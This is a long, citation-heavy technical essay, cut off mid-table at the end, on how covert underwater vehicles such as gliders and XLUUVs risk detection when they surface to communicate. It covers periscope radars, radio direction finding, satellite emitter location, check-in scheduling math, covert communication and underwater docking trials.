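The first US radar designed to find periscopes, the AN/APS-116, entered service in 1974. An operator had to pick out the periscope on a screen, and people are not very good at this. Rivers modelled radar operators mathematically in *Models for Radar Displays* (1971) and warned that real operators would do worse than the models because of boredom, fatigue and distractions.

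In the open ocean, the radar screen was fairly empty. After the Cold War the Navy turned to diesel submarines in coastal waters, where boats, buoys and debris also produce echoes, and in 1992 it asked for a system that could recognize periscopes automatically. *A Periscope Detection Radar* (Ousborne, Griffith and Yuan, 1997) describes the program that followed, which started from the APS-137 radar. The antenna turns 300 times a minute, so it scans each point 25 times in five seconds.

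On each scan, the software marks every echo above a threshold, which is deliberately set so low that the sea alone produces a mark about once every 256 feet. The software then looks for marks that persist from scan to scan. A periscope moving toward the radar at 10 knots covers 85 feet in five seconds, so it will not stay in the same one-foot cell. The software therefore tests 31 possible speeds, up to 15 knots toward or away from the radar, and counts the marks along the path for each speed. It declares a detection if at least 13 of the 25 scans have a mark along the same path. This requires correcting for the aircraft's own movement to within a foot.

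The 13-of-25 rule rejects random noise well. A mast that crosses the threshold on 70 percent of scans has a 98 percent chance of reaching 13 crossings, while noise that crosses it on 5 percent of scans has a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. These probabilities are correct only if scans are independent, but a breaking wave that reflects strongly on one scan usually does so on the next. Ousborne and colleagues found many orders of magnitude more spikes than independent clutter would produce.

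A second stage therefore examines the five seconds of data behind each detection, including the length and shape of the echo, to distinguish a mast from a wave or another small object. The goal for the aircraft version was one false alarm per mission, and mistaking a small boat for a periscope counted as a false alarm.

Watching for longer would also help, because the number of spikes that persist falls roughly tenfold with each extra second. The designers could not wait much longer without missing brief periscope exposures, but a radar has far more time to observe a glider making a call.

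The Navy tested the system on the destroyer USS Stump in 1998. Nisbett's *The Impact of Modern Radar Technology on Submarine Tactical Employment* describes the deployment from the perspective of the squadron's staff. The software filtered out as many as 100 wave detections a second, and the system's range of about 20,000 yards (18 kilometers) let a ship detect a periscope before the submarine could see the ship. Flight tests in 1999 were less successful, with many more false alarms than expected in some sea states. Waves caused more trouble than boats or buoys. Shannon and Moser report that further flights in 2001 resolved the problem, but their history doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The Office of Naval Research paid for both the program and the history, so an independent assessment would be more convincing.

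### How far away a radar can detect a periscope

The table gives figures for the APS-137 at an altitude of 500 feet against a periscope of 1 square meter. The first row gives the nominal performance from a shorter account, *A History of U.S. Navy Airborne and Shipboard Periscope Detection Radar* (Shannon, 2014). The other two rows come from a model in the longer history.

| Sea state | Typical wave height | Range at which the radar can detect the periscope |
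|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.25 m | 19 nautical miles, with a 50 percent chance and about one false alarm an hour |
| 4 | 1.25 to 2.5 m | almost to the horizon at 27.5 nautical miles |
| 5 | 2.5 to 4 m | within about 3.5 nautical miles, or from about 21 almost to the horizon |

The gap in the last row, from 3.5 to 21 nautical miles, occurs because waves at those ranges reflect enough energy to hide the target. Closer in, the beam has not spread much, so each patch it covers holds less water. Farther out, the beam meets the sea at a very shallow angle, so the waves send less energy back.

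The model seems optimistic, since it predicts a longer range in sea state 4 than the nominal figure for calmer water. Results at sea also vary with wind direction, mast height and operator skill. Shannon reports that results varied widely in exercises in the early 1990s that used the older APS-116.

### Later radars, and what they would make of a glider

The Navy never built the fleet demonstration units it had planned, but it used the program's methods in later radars. The AN/APS-153, on MH-60R helicopters, has a processor designed to run the program's algorithms. The Navy also added a periscope-detection mode to the AN/SPQ-9B, a shipboard radar that detects low-flying missiles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Advances in periscope-hunting anti-submarine radar promises to keep the enemy's head down* reports that the first test of this mode took place aboard the cruiser USS Lake Champlain.

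The software from the 1990s might well detect a drifting glider but reject it as probable debris, because that was how it classified objects that bobbed about without going anywhere. It selected masts that moved steadily at the speed of a submarine, which needs about 2 knots to steer and rarely exceeds 10 with its periscope up. An XLUUV that keeps moving with its mast up looks much more like a periscope. A navy could change the rule to find gliders, but it would then have to investigate a lot of buoys.

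A slower radar might also be good enough to detect a surfaced glider. In June 1990 the Navy tested the long-range radar of its E-2C early-warning aircraft against periscopes near the Bahamas, with promising results. That radar scans each point only once every 10 to 12 seconds, which is too slow for a periscope that appears briefly. But it would scan a glider 25 to 60 times during 5 to 10 minutes on the surface.

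Radar can be useful even when it detects nothing. Shannon describes how submarine crews keep their masts down when radar is present, which limits what they can do. An underwater vehicle programmed to stay down when radar is nearby would miss its check-in windows, so a navy could delay the vehicle's orders without knowing the vehicle was there.

### How radio reports gave away the U-boats

A transmission can reveal a vehicle that radar has missed. The best-known case is the German submarine campaign in the Atlantic during the Second World War. German commanders controlled the U-boats by radio from a headquarters on shore. When a group was attacking a convoy, the boats reported on a shared frequency, and headquarters repeated the reports so that every boat would receive them. A boat that could not find the convoy could ask headquarters to have another boat send homing signals.

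According to *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, a declassified US history, U-boats and their bases used high-frequency radio, and headquarters repeated its messages at very low frequency to make sure they arrived. A U-boat could give away its position by sending a report, but not by receiving an order.

High-frequency signals can reflect off the upper atmosphere and travel thousands of kilometers, so Allied stations on different coasts could take bearings on the same U-boat transmission. The U-boat was near the point where the bearings crossed. A 1-degree error at 2,000 kilometers moves the estimated position by 35 kilometers, but that was still close enough to reroute a convoy or send an aircraft. Between 1942 and 1944, smaller direction finders became common on British warships, so escorts could follow a bearing toward a nearby U-boat. By one estimate, high-frequency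 direction finding contributed to 24 percent of all U-boat sinkings.

Direction finding works even when the listener cannot read the message, so encryption does not protect against it. The Allies could also read much of the U-boat traffic. Commander Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's U-boat tracking organization, credited much of the Allied intelligence victory to direction finding, codebreaking and the huge volume of messages that centralized control produced.

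Radio silence made the U-boats safer but left headquarters with less information, so it came to rely partly on intercepted Allied reports to follow events at sea. Germany also tried to shorten the transmissions by developing Kurier, which sent a brief report in less than half a second so that an operator would have little chance to tune in and take a bearing. Kurier arrived too late in the war for wide use.

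### Satellites that locate transmitters

A modern vehicle's satellite call is harder to intercept from land. Iridium works at about 1.6 gigahertz, and signals at that frequency travel in nearly straight lines, so a station on the far side of an ocean can't receive them. For an antenna half a meter above the water, the horizon formula gives a range of about 12 nautical miles to a ship with a receiver at 70 feet, and about 125 to an aircraft at 10,000 feet. But a satellite 500 kilometers up has a line of sight to everything within about 2,400 kilometers.

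Companies such as HawkEye 360 in the United States and Unseenlabs in France now locate radio emitters at sea from orbit and sell the positions, often to customers looking for ships that have switched off their AIS signals. HawkEye 360 flies its satellites in groups of three and compares the signals they receive. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one satellite 100 microseconds before it reaches another, the transmitter is 30 kilometers closer to the first. That places it somewhere along a curve on the sea. A third satellite gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. The satellites' motion also shifts the frequency that each one receives, which gives another way to find the position.

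A short transmission makes this harder, partly because there is less signal to measure. A receiver can measure the frequency of a weak signal to within only about 120 hertz if it lasts 8 milliseconds, but to within about 0.1 hertz if it lasts ten seconds. An ordinary Iridium call provides much more signal than a single 8-millisecond burst. The terminal sends a burst of about that length every 90 milliseconds, so the Slocum glider ru39 could have sent more than 4,000 of them during its seven-minute call.

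A short transmission may also end before a listening satellite arrives. Suppose that satellites can receive signals from an area for P minutes out of every C, in a single stretch, and that a transmission of d minutes starts at a random time. As long as P + d is less than C:

chance that they overlap = (P + d)/C

If P is 10 and C is 60, the chance is 28 percent for a seven-minute call and 17 percent for a one-second burst, so the burst still leaves more than half of the risk. If satellites cover the area all the time, a shorter call doesn't keep the vehicle out of their view.

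A narrow beam can make a much bigger difference. A beam 10 degrees wide covers less than half of 1 percent of the sky, and a satellite outside it receives only leakage. If the leakage is 1,000 times weaker than the main beam, a listener outside the beam has to be about 30 times closer than one inside it to receive the signal equally well.

The difficulty with a narrow beam is the size of the antenna. By the rule in Shannon and Moser, a beam's width in radians is about 1.5 times the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At Iridium's frequency, a 10-degree beam needs an antenna 1.6 meters wide, which is about the length of a glider. At 30 gigahertz, 9 centimeters is enough, but the vehicle then has to keep the beam on a satellite while rolling in the waves. The small Iridium antennas on gliders transmit in almost every direction above the horizon.

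Locating a transmitter does not identify it. Iridium has more than two million subscribers, and a glider's call may look much like a fishing boat's. The call would be more suspicious if it came from a place where radar and cameras showed no boat.

### Images from space and plain eyesight

Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that navies must now assume satellites can detect submarines on the surface near their ports. Those submarines are about 170 meters long and use known routes. A small vehicle in the middle of an ocean is much harder to find, even if an image would show it, because someone has to photograph the right place during the minutes it is on the surface.

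If a satellite photographs a spot once a day at a random time, a vehicle that surfaces there for 10 minutes that day has a 0.7 percent chance of being on the surface when the photo is taken. The chance rises to 25 percent if the vehicle stays up for six hours. Ordinary cameras don't work through clouds or in darkness. Imaging radar does, but waves create clutter in its images.

False alarms also limit a wide search. Stefanick explains that a more sensitive detector misses fewer targets but raises more false alarms. An area of 100 by 100 kilometers contains 10 billion one-meter squares. If software wrongly flags one square in a million, analysts get 10,000 false detections from a single pass.

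Satellites are much less useful between check-ins. A moving submarine can disturb the surface, and radar can sometimes detect the disturbance from a distance. But Stefanick finds no available evidence that this method works reliably against large missile submarines when they are deep and slow, and a glider is far smaller and even slower.

People can also spot a mast by eye. US warships relied mainly on lookouts to spot periscopes during the Cold War, and Nisbett writes that pilots' eyes were still the main sensor against diesel submarines in the late 1990s. A person with normal vision can make out details of about one-sixtieth of a degree. A half-meter antenna appears that tall at 1.7 kilometers and becomes too thin to see at a much shorter distance, although foam or a bright hull may be visible from farther away. Many research gliders are painted bright colors to help recovery crews find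 them.

### A glider's antenna and an XLUUV's mast

For a smooth metal cylinder facing the radar squarely, the textbook formula for the radar cross section is:

peak cross section = 2πab²/λ

Here a is the radius, b is the exposed length and λ is the wavelength, about 3 centimeters for the APS-137. A periscope-sized mast with a radius of 10 centimeters and an exposed length of 1 meter has a peak radar cross-section of 21 square meters. A glider antenna with a radius of 1 centimeter and an exposed length of half a meter has a peak of 0.5 square meters. Both values fall steeply when the cylinder tilts, so engineers assume only 1 square meter for a periscope.

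At the same distance, the mast's peak radar echo is 40 times as strong as the antenna's. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so if the same ratio holds at other angles, the radar has to be about 2.5 times closer to receive an equal echo from the antenna. That would cut a range of 19 nautical miles to less than 8, and clutter could cut it further. The estimate is rough because the formula is less accurate for objects thinner than the wavelength, and a glider's fin or hull may add to the echo.

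| | Glider | XLUUV |
|---|---|---|
| Above the water | thin antenna, fin or wing tip | mast, or part of a 16-meter hull |
| Movement | drifts | can keep moving |
| Radio signal | the same if both use the same Iridium equipment | the same, but with room for an antenna with a narrower beam |
| Length in an image with 30-centimeter pixels | up to 7 pixels, mostly underwater | about 50 pixels if fully surfaced |
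| Time at the surface | 5 to 10 minutes per check-in | as long as a call, or longer if it runs its generators |

A glider's small size makes it harder to detect by radar or camera but does not hide its radio signal. For an XLUUV with diesel generators, the check-in may not be the main risk of detection. Shannon cites a NATO database indicating that diesel submarines may have a mast up for more than half of their time underway, partly because they need air to recharge their batteries. An XLUUV also surfaces for air to recharge, and its engines produce heat and noise. Shortening the check-in from minutes to seconds makes little difference to radar detection if the vehicle then stays up to charge its batteries.

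### What is classified or unpublished

No public figure gives the chance of detecting a given vehicle at one check-in. The Office of Naval Research sponsored a separate history of how well periscope radars performed in operations, but it is classified. Navies also don't publish the radar cross sections of their XLUUVs, the sensitivity of their interception satellites or a full account of where they search.

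For a single sensor, the chance of counter-detection is the product of three probabilities: that the sensor covers the area at the right time, that it detects the vehicle, and that someone recognizes the contact. Published radar ranges help estimate only the second, and they are for periscopes. If the second and third are both 50 percent, the chance of counter-detection is 0.25 percent when the sensor covers 1 percent of check-ins and 25 percent when it covers all of them. A planner who enters a single percentage for counter-detection is therefore mostly guessing how closely the other side is watching, and the error grows as risk accumulates over a mission.

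## Weighing detection against control in a surfacing plan

Each check-in window gives the other side one more chance to discover a covert vehicle. If that chance is p and the mission has n windows, the vehicle stays undiscovered with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

mission risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares three schedules over 30 days, with p set at 1 percent purely as an illustration.

| Schedule | Windows | Mission risk | Average wait for an order | Longest wait |
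|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four a day | 120 | 70% | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| One a day | 30 | 26% | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| One every three days | 10 | 10% | 36 hours | 72 hours |

Going from four windows a day to one cuts the risk of detection by 44 percentage points and adds 9 hours to the average wait. Going from one a day to one every three days cuts the risk by only another 16 points and adds another 24 hours, so the second reduction removes much less risk for each hour of added wait.

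Making each window safer lowers the risk about as well as scheduling fewer windows. If the planner can reduce p to 0.25 percent, four windows a day carry the same 26 percent risk as one a day did before, and the average wait stays at 3 hours.

The weak point in this calculation is p. *Detection of a Target Leaving Intermittent Traces* (Washburn, 1981) covers a similar problem, in which a moving target occasionally leaves patches of material in the water. In one example, two published models of ocean turbulence gave 0.44 and 1.55 contacts per patch, which differ by a factor of 3.5. If p were 3.5 times higher, the risk for one window a day would be 66 percent instead of 26 percent.

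### When windows are not independent

The formula assumes that the chance of detection in each window is independent of the others, but a patrol aircraft may work the same area for days, and a storm that hides a mast in the morning will probably still hide it in the afternoon. *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1987) considers the extreme case, in which the same random factors determine whether the vehicle is detected in every window. The combined risk is then no higher than that of the riskiest single window, so the mission risk stays at 1 percent on any schedule.

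Forrest also describes a model, used for sonar, that lies between the extremes. Conditions stay the same until a random moment, then switch to new ones that have nothing to do with the old. If the average time between switches is τ, the gap between windows is T and p is the same at every window:

mission risk = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Bp)ⁿ⁻¹, where B = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

B is the chance that conditions have changed since the last window.

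| Schedule | Independent windows | Conditions change every three days on average | Conditions never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four a day | 70.1% | 10.0% | 1% |
| One a day | 26.0% | 8.8% | 1% |
| One every three days | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |

In the middle column, the schedule hardly matters. A vehicle that has surfaced unnoticed will probably do so again six hours later, because the conditions are probably the same. Forrest warns that people use this model more out of habit than because experiments support it. The model also understates the risk of detection, because it assumes a sensor that misses the vehicle once will keep missing it until conditions change. The true risk is probably somewhere between the first two columns.

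Dependence between windows can also increase the risk of detection. A doubtful radar contact may bring more aircraft, which raises p at the next window. A vehicle that surfaces at the same hours along a straight track also helps a searcher predict where to look.

### Detection in the interval rule

The square-root rule for the best gap, T = √(2c/λk), can include detection in c, the cost of one surfacing. In the earlier example (c = 1, λ = 0.01, k = 2), the best gap was 10 hours. Suppose that discovery costs 1,000 units. A 1 percent chance of it adds 10 to each surfacing, so c becomes 11:

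T = √(2 × 11 / 0.02) = √1,100 ≈ 33 hours

The exact conditions give 31 hours if the mission ends when trouble is first discovered, and 38 hours if it continues. A vehicle that kept surfacing every 10 hours would lose 1.2 units an hour instead of 0.66.

This result depends on the windows being independent. If conditions last three days on average, each window adds a detection penalty of 10B instead of 10, because a window carries new risk only if conditions have changed. The best gap is then about 10.5 hours, almost the same as with no detection risk. A planner can therefore learn more about the right schedule by finding out how long the other side's patrols stay in one area than by refining the estimate of p.

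The rule also needs a realistic value for k. If being detected would do great harm on a mission, a mistake often would too. If an hour of uncorrected trouble also becomes 11 times as harmful, the two changes cancel and the best gap is 10 hours again.

### One-way and two-way windows

A vehicle can also surface only to listen, without transmitting. Iridium's Burst service broadcasts one message to any number of receivers in a chosen region, and the company says customers can set their receivers never to transmit. Ground Control, which sells a receiver of this kind to armed forces, says the receiver sends no acknowledgement and does not replace two-way communication in every situation.

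Navies have long sent orders to submarines this way. According to FAS's *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, the US Navy's broadcast to submarines is a continuous sequence of messages, sent in order of priority and normally lasting two hours. A vehicle that listened for 10 minutes would hear a twelfth of it, so an urgent order has to be repeated more than once in each sequence.

A vehicle that only listens sends no radio signal, but its antenna still has to be above the water to receive one from a satellite. Suppose half of the 1 percent risk per surfacing comes from transmitting and half from being spotted by radar or by eye. A vehicle that listens four times a day but transmits only every third day then has a mission risk of 48 percent, compared with 70 percent if it transmits every time it surfaces. If all the risk came from transmitting, the 48 percent would fall to 10 percent. In both cases,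 a recall order takes 3 hours on average to reach the vehicle, and reports arrive every three days.

A receive-only window lets a pilot recall or retask the vehicle or abort its mission, but the pilot gets no confirmation. If the vehicle has a 90 percent chance of receiving a message in each window, and failures are independent, a recall repeated over three windows has a 99.9 percent chance of arriving. The pilot still can't tell whether the vehicle is on its way home or on the seabed until the rendezvous.

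Repeating orders also changes how a pilot should write them. A vehicle can safely receive "Go to this position" three times, but receiving "Move 10 kilometers north" three times could send it 30 kilometers north. Each order needs a serial number, so the vehicle acts on it only once, and an expiry time, so the vehicle ignores it if it arrives too late.

A one-way window can also run from the vehicle to shore. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a British trial in which small sail-powered boats will listen for sound signals from XV Excalibur, an XLUUV, while it stays submerged. People on shore can learn where the vehicle is and whether it is working properly, but a boat that only listens cannot deliver a recall.

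### Other ways to reduce exposure

| Choice | What it reduces | What it costs in control |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter messages | time on the air | the pilot has less information to judge by |
| Quieter places | the number of ships and aircraft nearby | a recall waits while the vehicle travels there |
| Irregular times | the other side's ability to predict a surfacing | longer waits, and a missed window is harder to recognize |
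| Trailing antenna | mast and hull above the water | mostly slow, one-way orders, with limits on depth and speed |
| Released buoy or small vehicle | the link between the signal and the vehicle's position | a limited supply, and often no way for an answer to get back |
| Surfacing only on an event | the number of windows | no limit on how long a recall waits |

A vehicle can hide its transmissions in background noise by keeping the signal weak, but this limits how much it can send. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) builds on the square root law, under which the number of bits a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the transmission's duration. Twice as much data therefore takes four times as long. If a 64-bit report of position and battery charge took a millisecond, the 34 kilobytes that the Slocum glider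 ru39 sent in its May check-in would take about five hours at the same risk of detection. These numbers are only a guide, because the law describes very long transmissions and an ordinary Iridium terminal does not try to hide its signal in this way. Still, a covert vehicle can clearly send a status code much more often than the data it summarizes.

**Irregular times.** Bash and colleagues prove that a sender can hide more if the listener does not know when to listen. A listener who has to watch thousands of time slots will see larger rises in power by chance than one who watches a single slot, and must set a higher threshold to avoid constant false alarms. The amount the sender can hide grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of slots, so going from 100 possible slots to 10,000 increases it by only about 41 percent.

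Irregular gaps between surfacings make orders wait longer. If the vehicle surfaces completely at random, four times a day on average, the average wait doubles from 3 to 6 hours and has no upper limit. If each gap is instead a random length between 3 and 9 hours, the average wait is 3 hours 15 minutes and the longest is 9 hours. Operators lose very little control with the second schedule. The vehicle and the shore computer can both calculate the surfacing times from a secret number loaded before launch, so the pilot still knows when the vehicle has missed a window.

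An XLUUV at 3 knots takes almost seven hours to reach a quiet area 20 nautical miles away and as long to return, so it could not make this trip for every check-in and still keep four windows a day. Moving away from ships also does not reduce the risk of detection by satellite.

**Buoys and small vehicles.** *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes a fictional scenario in which a large vehicle tracking a submarine releases a small vehicle to surface and send a compressed report, so that the large one can maintain contact. Cellula Robotics and ecoSUB demonstrated this use of very small vehicles in 2022. If the small vehicle waits two hours before transmitting while the large one moves off at 3 knots, a searcher who locates the signal has almost 400 square kilometers to search for the large vehicle. However, the report is two hours old when it is sent, and a vehicle that carries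 10 messengers can report only 10 times.

**Surfacing on an event.** RAND describes the tradeoff for a vehicle that has collected information that seems important. If the vehicle waits for its next scheduled transmission, the information may arrive too late to be useful. If it transmits early, it spends energy and risks discovery for information that may turn out to be trivial. RAND considered it potentially worse for the vehicle to fail to recognize important information at all. Since a pilot can't trigger a surfacing either, event triggers should supplement a schedule instead of replacing it.

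*Covert Communications with Constrained Age of Information* (2020) first limits the average age of the receiver's latest update, then finds the transmission rate that makes detection hardest within that limit. A surfacing plan can sensibly follow the same order by first setting the longest acceptable wait for a recall, then choosing the least detectable schedule that meets it.

### RAND's advice to the US Navy in 2009

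In 2009 RAND reviewed more than 40 missions that the US Navy's 2004 plan had proposed for underwater vehicles. It concluded that the less a vehicle can send to a human, the more it has to interpret and decide on its own. More bandwidth would have meant exposing a mast for longer, but the software of the time was not ready to make the decisions alone. RAND reported that vehicles could recognize sailboats under some conditions and had a limited ability to recognize warships from their outlines. In a survey of developers, autonomy came first among the long-term challenges and energy second.

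RAND therefore advised against using underwater vehicles for complex intelligence missions, such as judging the importance of intercepted conversations. It recommended simpler work, including finding mines, measuring the ocean, inspecting cables and placing sensors on the seabed.

RAND also pointed out that a covert vehicle in trouble can't surface and signal for help, as an oceanographic one can. It preferred that a failed military vehicle sink, because the other side might find it if it floated or washed ashore. A Seaglider does the opposite by default, waiting at the surface and calling. Sinking, the military vehicle's last safety measure, also removes the evidence of what happened to it, so the operator can learn less from its silence.

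### What has changed

The constraint on energy has eased most. RAND's example of long endurance was the Seahorse vehicle, which had run for roughly 300 hours. In March 2026 Fletcher reported in Military Times that the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had chosen Anduril's Dive-XL for an XLUUV program. It is all-electric, does not need to surface for air, and can travel more than 2,000 nautical miles, which would take about four weeks at 3 knots. Strachan gives Cellula's Guardian a submerged endurance of 45 days. Vehicles like these no longer have to surface to run generators, when they could also check in, so the planner has to justify each check-in.

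Satellite links have improved too. RAND doubted that Iridium could afford to replace its satellites. The network survived, and in May 2025 Iridium (2025) announced a version of its small messaging module for secure one-way or two-way messaging by the US government and approved allies.

*Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) models a group in which one vehicle surfaces to collect the orders and passes them to the others by sound. The others limit their transmission power so that an eavesdropper is less likely to hear them. If each window carried a 1 percent chance of discovery and five vehicles each surfaced once a day, the chance that the other side would discover at least one in 30 days would be 78 percent. If only the leader surfaced, it would be 26 percent, plus whatever risk the sound signals add. The drawback for control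 is that losing the leader cuts off the whole group.

Staying submerged has also become less safe. Strachan reports that at the US Navy's Lanternfish exercise in 2026, the company Ultra Maritime combined passive sonar with an active sonar buoy to detect and locate underwater vehicles. If the risk of discovery underwater is 0.5 percent a day, it comes to 14 percent over 30 days. A vehicle that surfaces every three days has a total risk of 22 percent, so cancelling its last 10 windows would lower the risk by only 8 percentage points and leave no means of recalling it for a month.

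### Can better autonomy replace check-ins?

One view is that check-ins are a workaround for weak software and will disappear as the software improves. Vehicles that can stay submerged for weeks make operating without check-ins practical, and simulations suggest that a group can cope with some setbacks without help from shore. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models vehicles that search neighboring strips of seabed and exchange messages only where their paths come closest, so they need only a short communication range, which is harder to detect. When one vehicle is lost, the others rearrange the search and cover significantly more of the area than vehicles that do not communicate.

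The opposing view is that covert missions need human judgment most, because a mistake on one can start a crisis. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) considers vehicles that follow submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Unreliable autonomy could cause a collision or expose the vehicle, and a government that misread its behavior could raise a false alarm and escalate. US special operations forces also expect people to stay in charge. Captain James Clark, commander of a naval special warfare task force, says in *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) that the "human is going to tell the machine" what to do, and that operators still have to learn to trust these systems.

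The interval rule helps to separate problems that software can fix from those it can't. Problems can arise aboard the vehicle, such as a fault or an obstacle, or on shore, such as a ceasefire, a change in the rules of engagement or a friendly submarine's move into the area. Better software reduces only the problems that arise aboard. If these make up nine out of ten problems and the software learns to handle them all, λ falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the best gap grows from 33 hours to about 105. Further improvements in the software can't lengthen the gap, because the vehicle still has to receive word of events such as a ceasefire from shore.

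For a ceasefire, a vehicle must receive an order but does not necessarily have to send a report. Better autonomy is therefore a good reason to make some two-way windows receive-only, but not to stop listening for orders.

A vehicle following a submarine can collide with it too quickly for any check-in schedule to help. People have to deal with that risk before launch, for instance by setting a minimum distance the vehicle must keep from the submarine.

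## Underwater docking stations

A dock holds the vehicle in place while it recharges, so a session can last for hours instead of minutes. Entering the dock is the difficult part, because the vehicle has to reach a small target after hours without a satellite fix.

### From the return leg to the release

*Underwater Docking Approach and Homing to Enable Persistent Operation* (2021), from Purdue University, divides the return into five stages. The vehicle heads for the area using its ordinary navigation, uses sound to reach the start of an approach path, and follows that path. For the last few meters it switches to a faster and more accurate sensor, usually a camera. It then keeps its motor running until the dock has caught it.

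Most docks use an ultra-short baseline system for the acoustic stage of docking. One side sends a signal, the other replies, and the delay gives the distance. The reply reaches closely spaced receivers at slightly different times, which gives the direction. *Underwater Acoustically Guided Docking Method Based on Multi-Stage Planning* (2023), from Northeastern University in Shenyang, China, puts the range of acoustic guidance at up to 3 kilometers.

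The Shenyang vehicle lines up with the dock's entrance from 80 meters away and approaches at 0.3 meters per second. If it strays more than a meter from the center line, the software steers it back. Over the last 1.5 meters it holds a fixed heading, because small position errors change the dock's apparent direction much more at close range. An error of 20 centimeters changes it by about 0.1 degrees at 80 meters, but by almost 8 degrees at 1.5 meters.

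Cameras can guide the final approach. Purdue's software blurs the image and steers toward the brightest pixel, which should be a lamp on the dock. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) fixed 21 printed markers, similar to QR codes, to its dock at a depth of 90 meters. The vehicle's software works out its position from the size and angle of each marker. Large markers are visible from farther away, and small ones around the entrance still fit in the camera's view when the vehicle is close.

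How a vehicle docks depends on how it moves. A torpedo-shaped vehicle has to keep moving to steer, so it can drive into a funnel or run onto a pole. *WHOI Passive Capture Latch for ODYSSEY Class AUVs* describes a vehicle that hits a vertical steel pole at about 1.2 meters per second and grips it with a latch on its nose. The vehicle can approach a pole from any direction but has to enter a funnel from the front. A hovering vehicle can land on a platform, as in *Control System Design and Experiments for Autonomous Underwater Helicopter Docking Procedure* (2024), from Zhejiang University in China. In a pool 6 meters deep, the vehicle paused at three heights above the dock before touching down.

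Once the vehicle is in place, the dock charges it, usually by induction. An alternating current in a coil on the dock produces a current in a coil on the vehicle, so no metal is exposed. JPT's *Connected Deep*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, explains that the offshore industry prefers induction because plugs need precise alignment, their pins corrode, and they last for only 500 to 1,000 connections, or less than three years at one a day. The industry's docks charge at 2.5 kilowatts, so a large vehicle with a battery of 20 to 80 kilowatt-hours needs 8 to 32 hours for a full charge.

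The same coupling carries data at 100 megabits per second. A gigabyte takes 80 seconds to transfer, compared with almost four months over a glider's Iridium link at 100 bytes per second. The vehicle can upload its full record, including images, and pilots have the whole charging period to study it before they send new orders.

### How the dock reaches shore

A dock can connect to shore through a cable or a buoy. At Equinor's Njord oil and gas field off Norway, a cable connects the dock to the platform above. According to Offshore Engineer's *Saipem's Hydrone-R Marks Subsea Milestone at Equinor's Njord Field*, pilots in Stavanger use the platform's communication link to steer the vehicle directly or upload a mission for it to carry out alone.

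A buoy lets an operator put a dock far from any cable, but power and bandwidth are scarce. Singh and Yoerger's *AOSN MURI* describes a 1998 dock for the Autonomous Ocean Sampling Network, a US research project. The dock ran on about 5,000 flashlight batteries and had to support six 12-hour missions in a little over four months. It drew 35 watts when running and 0.1 watts when asleep, so the team had it switch on once every two hours, for about two minutes, to start up, collect data from the vehicle and check for messages from shore. Outside missions and charging, this cycle reduced the average draw to about 0.7 watts.

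The dock stored all the vehicle's data but sent only a compressed sample by satellite. A pilot's order could wait up to two hours even when the vehicle was docked. When choosing a buoy, how often the dock checks for messages therefore matters, as well as how fast it can exchange data with the vehicle.

Some buoys can also supply power. In October 2015 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) installed a dock off the US East Coast, below a buoy that provided electricity and a link to shore, as WHOI's *Docked and Ready* reports. Researchers at Oregon State University want to power docks with wave energy. PMEC's *A New Paradigm for Ocean Interaction* describes their test in a laboratory channel, where a robot entered a submerged dock under waves 50 centimeters high.

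### Results from the sea

In *Docking for an autonomous ocean sampling network* (2001), Singh, Bellingham and colleagues report that their vehicle could home in on the pole from any direction, detect a miss and set itself up for a better second attempt. They call the system extremely successful at homing, latching, aligning the charging coils and leaving. In the 1998 account, the team had demonstrated each part at sea but still hoped to show that the complete system was reliable.

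*The Development and Ocean Testing of an AUV Docking Station* (Hobson, McEwen and colleagues, 2007) describes a dock that MBARI built for a vehicle 54 centimeters in diameter. MBARI designed the dock for cabled observatories up to 4 kilometers deep but tested it in much shallower water. The vehicle docked, delivered its data, received a new mission plan, recharged, and switched fully off and on again. It docked four times in a row in the open ocean. That is encouraging, but a vehicle that succeeds only half the time would still have a 6 percent chance of four straight successes.

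More recent research trials give the number of attempts:

| Trial | Guidance near the dock | Successful dockings |
|---|---|---|
| NTNU, 90 m deep, original path | camera and markers | 22 of 30 |
| NTNU, 90 m deep, wider path from the sides | camera and markers | 19 of 20 |
| Shenyang, lake | sound | 11 of 14 |
| Shenyang, shallow sea | sound | 6 of 8 |
| Shenyang, lake, without acoustic corrections | the vehicle's own motion sensors | 4 of 7 |
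| Purdue, final approach only | camera and lamp | 12 of 17 |

The NTNU result is the best in the table. In the first trials the vehicle docked 9 times out of 10 from the front, but only 7 from the left and 6 from the right. The team then moved the side paths farther from the dock, which raised the left and right scores to 10 and 9. With only ten attempts per direction, a system with a true success rate of 70 percent would still score 9 or 10 about 15 percent of the time.

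*Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* also reports only separate tests of docking and acoustic homing. The vehicle that docked had a data cable attached throughout so that people could watch and step in. In the homing tests, the vehicle received its position estimates through a cable. Nobody has yet shown that this system can return from a distance and dock without a cable.

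The offshore industry has much more experience. Hydrone-R, a vehicle that the Italian contractor Saipem keeps at Njord, docked more than 280 times in 240 days of operation, according to JPT. JPT's *Comments* reports 99.9 percent availability over more than 400 days, or about ten hours of downtime. Saipem now puts the total at over 500 days on the seabed. These figures show that a vehicle can operate from a dock for months, but availability does not measure docking success, and nobody has published the number of failed attempts. Pilots also steered Hydrone-R remotely for part of its work, so the record does not show how well it would perform autonomously.

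### Why attempts fail

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
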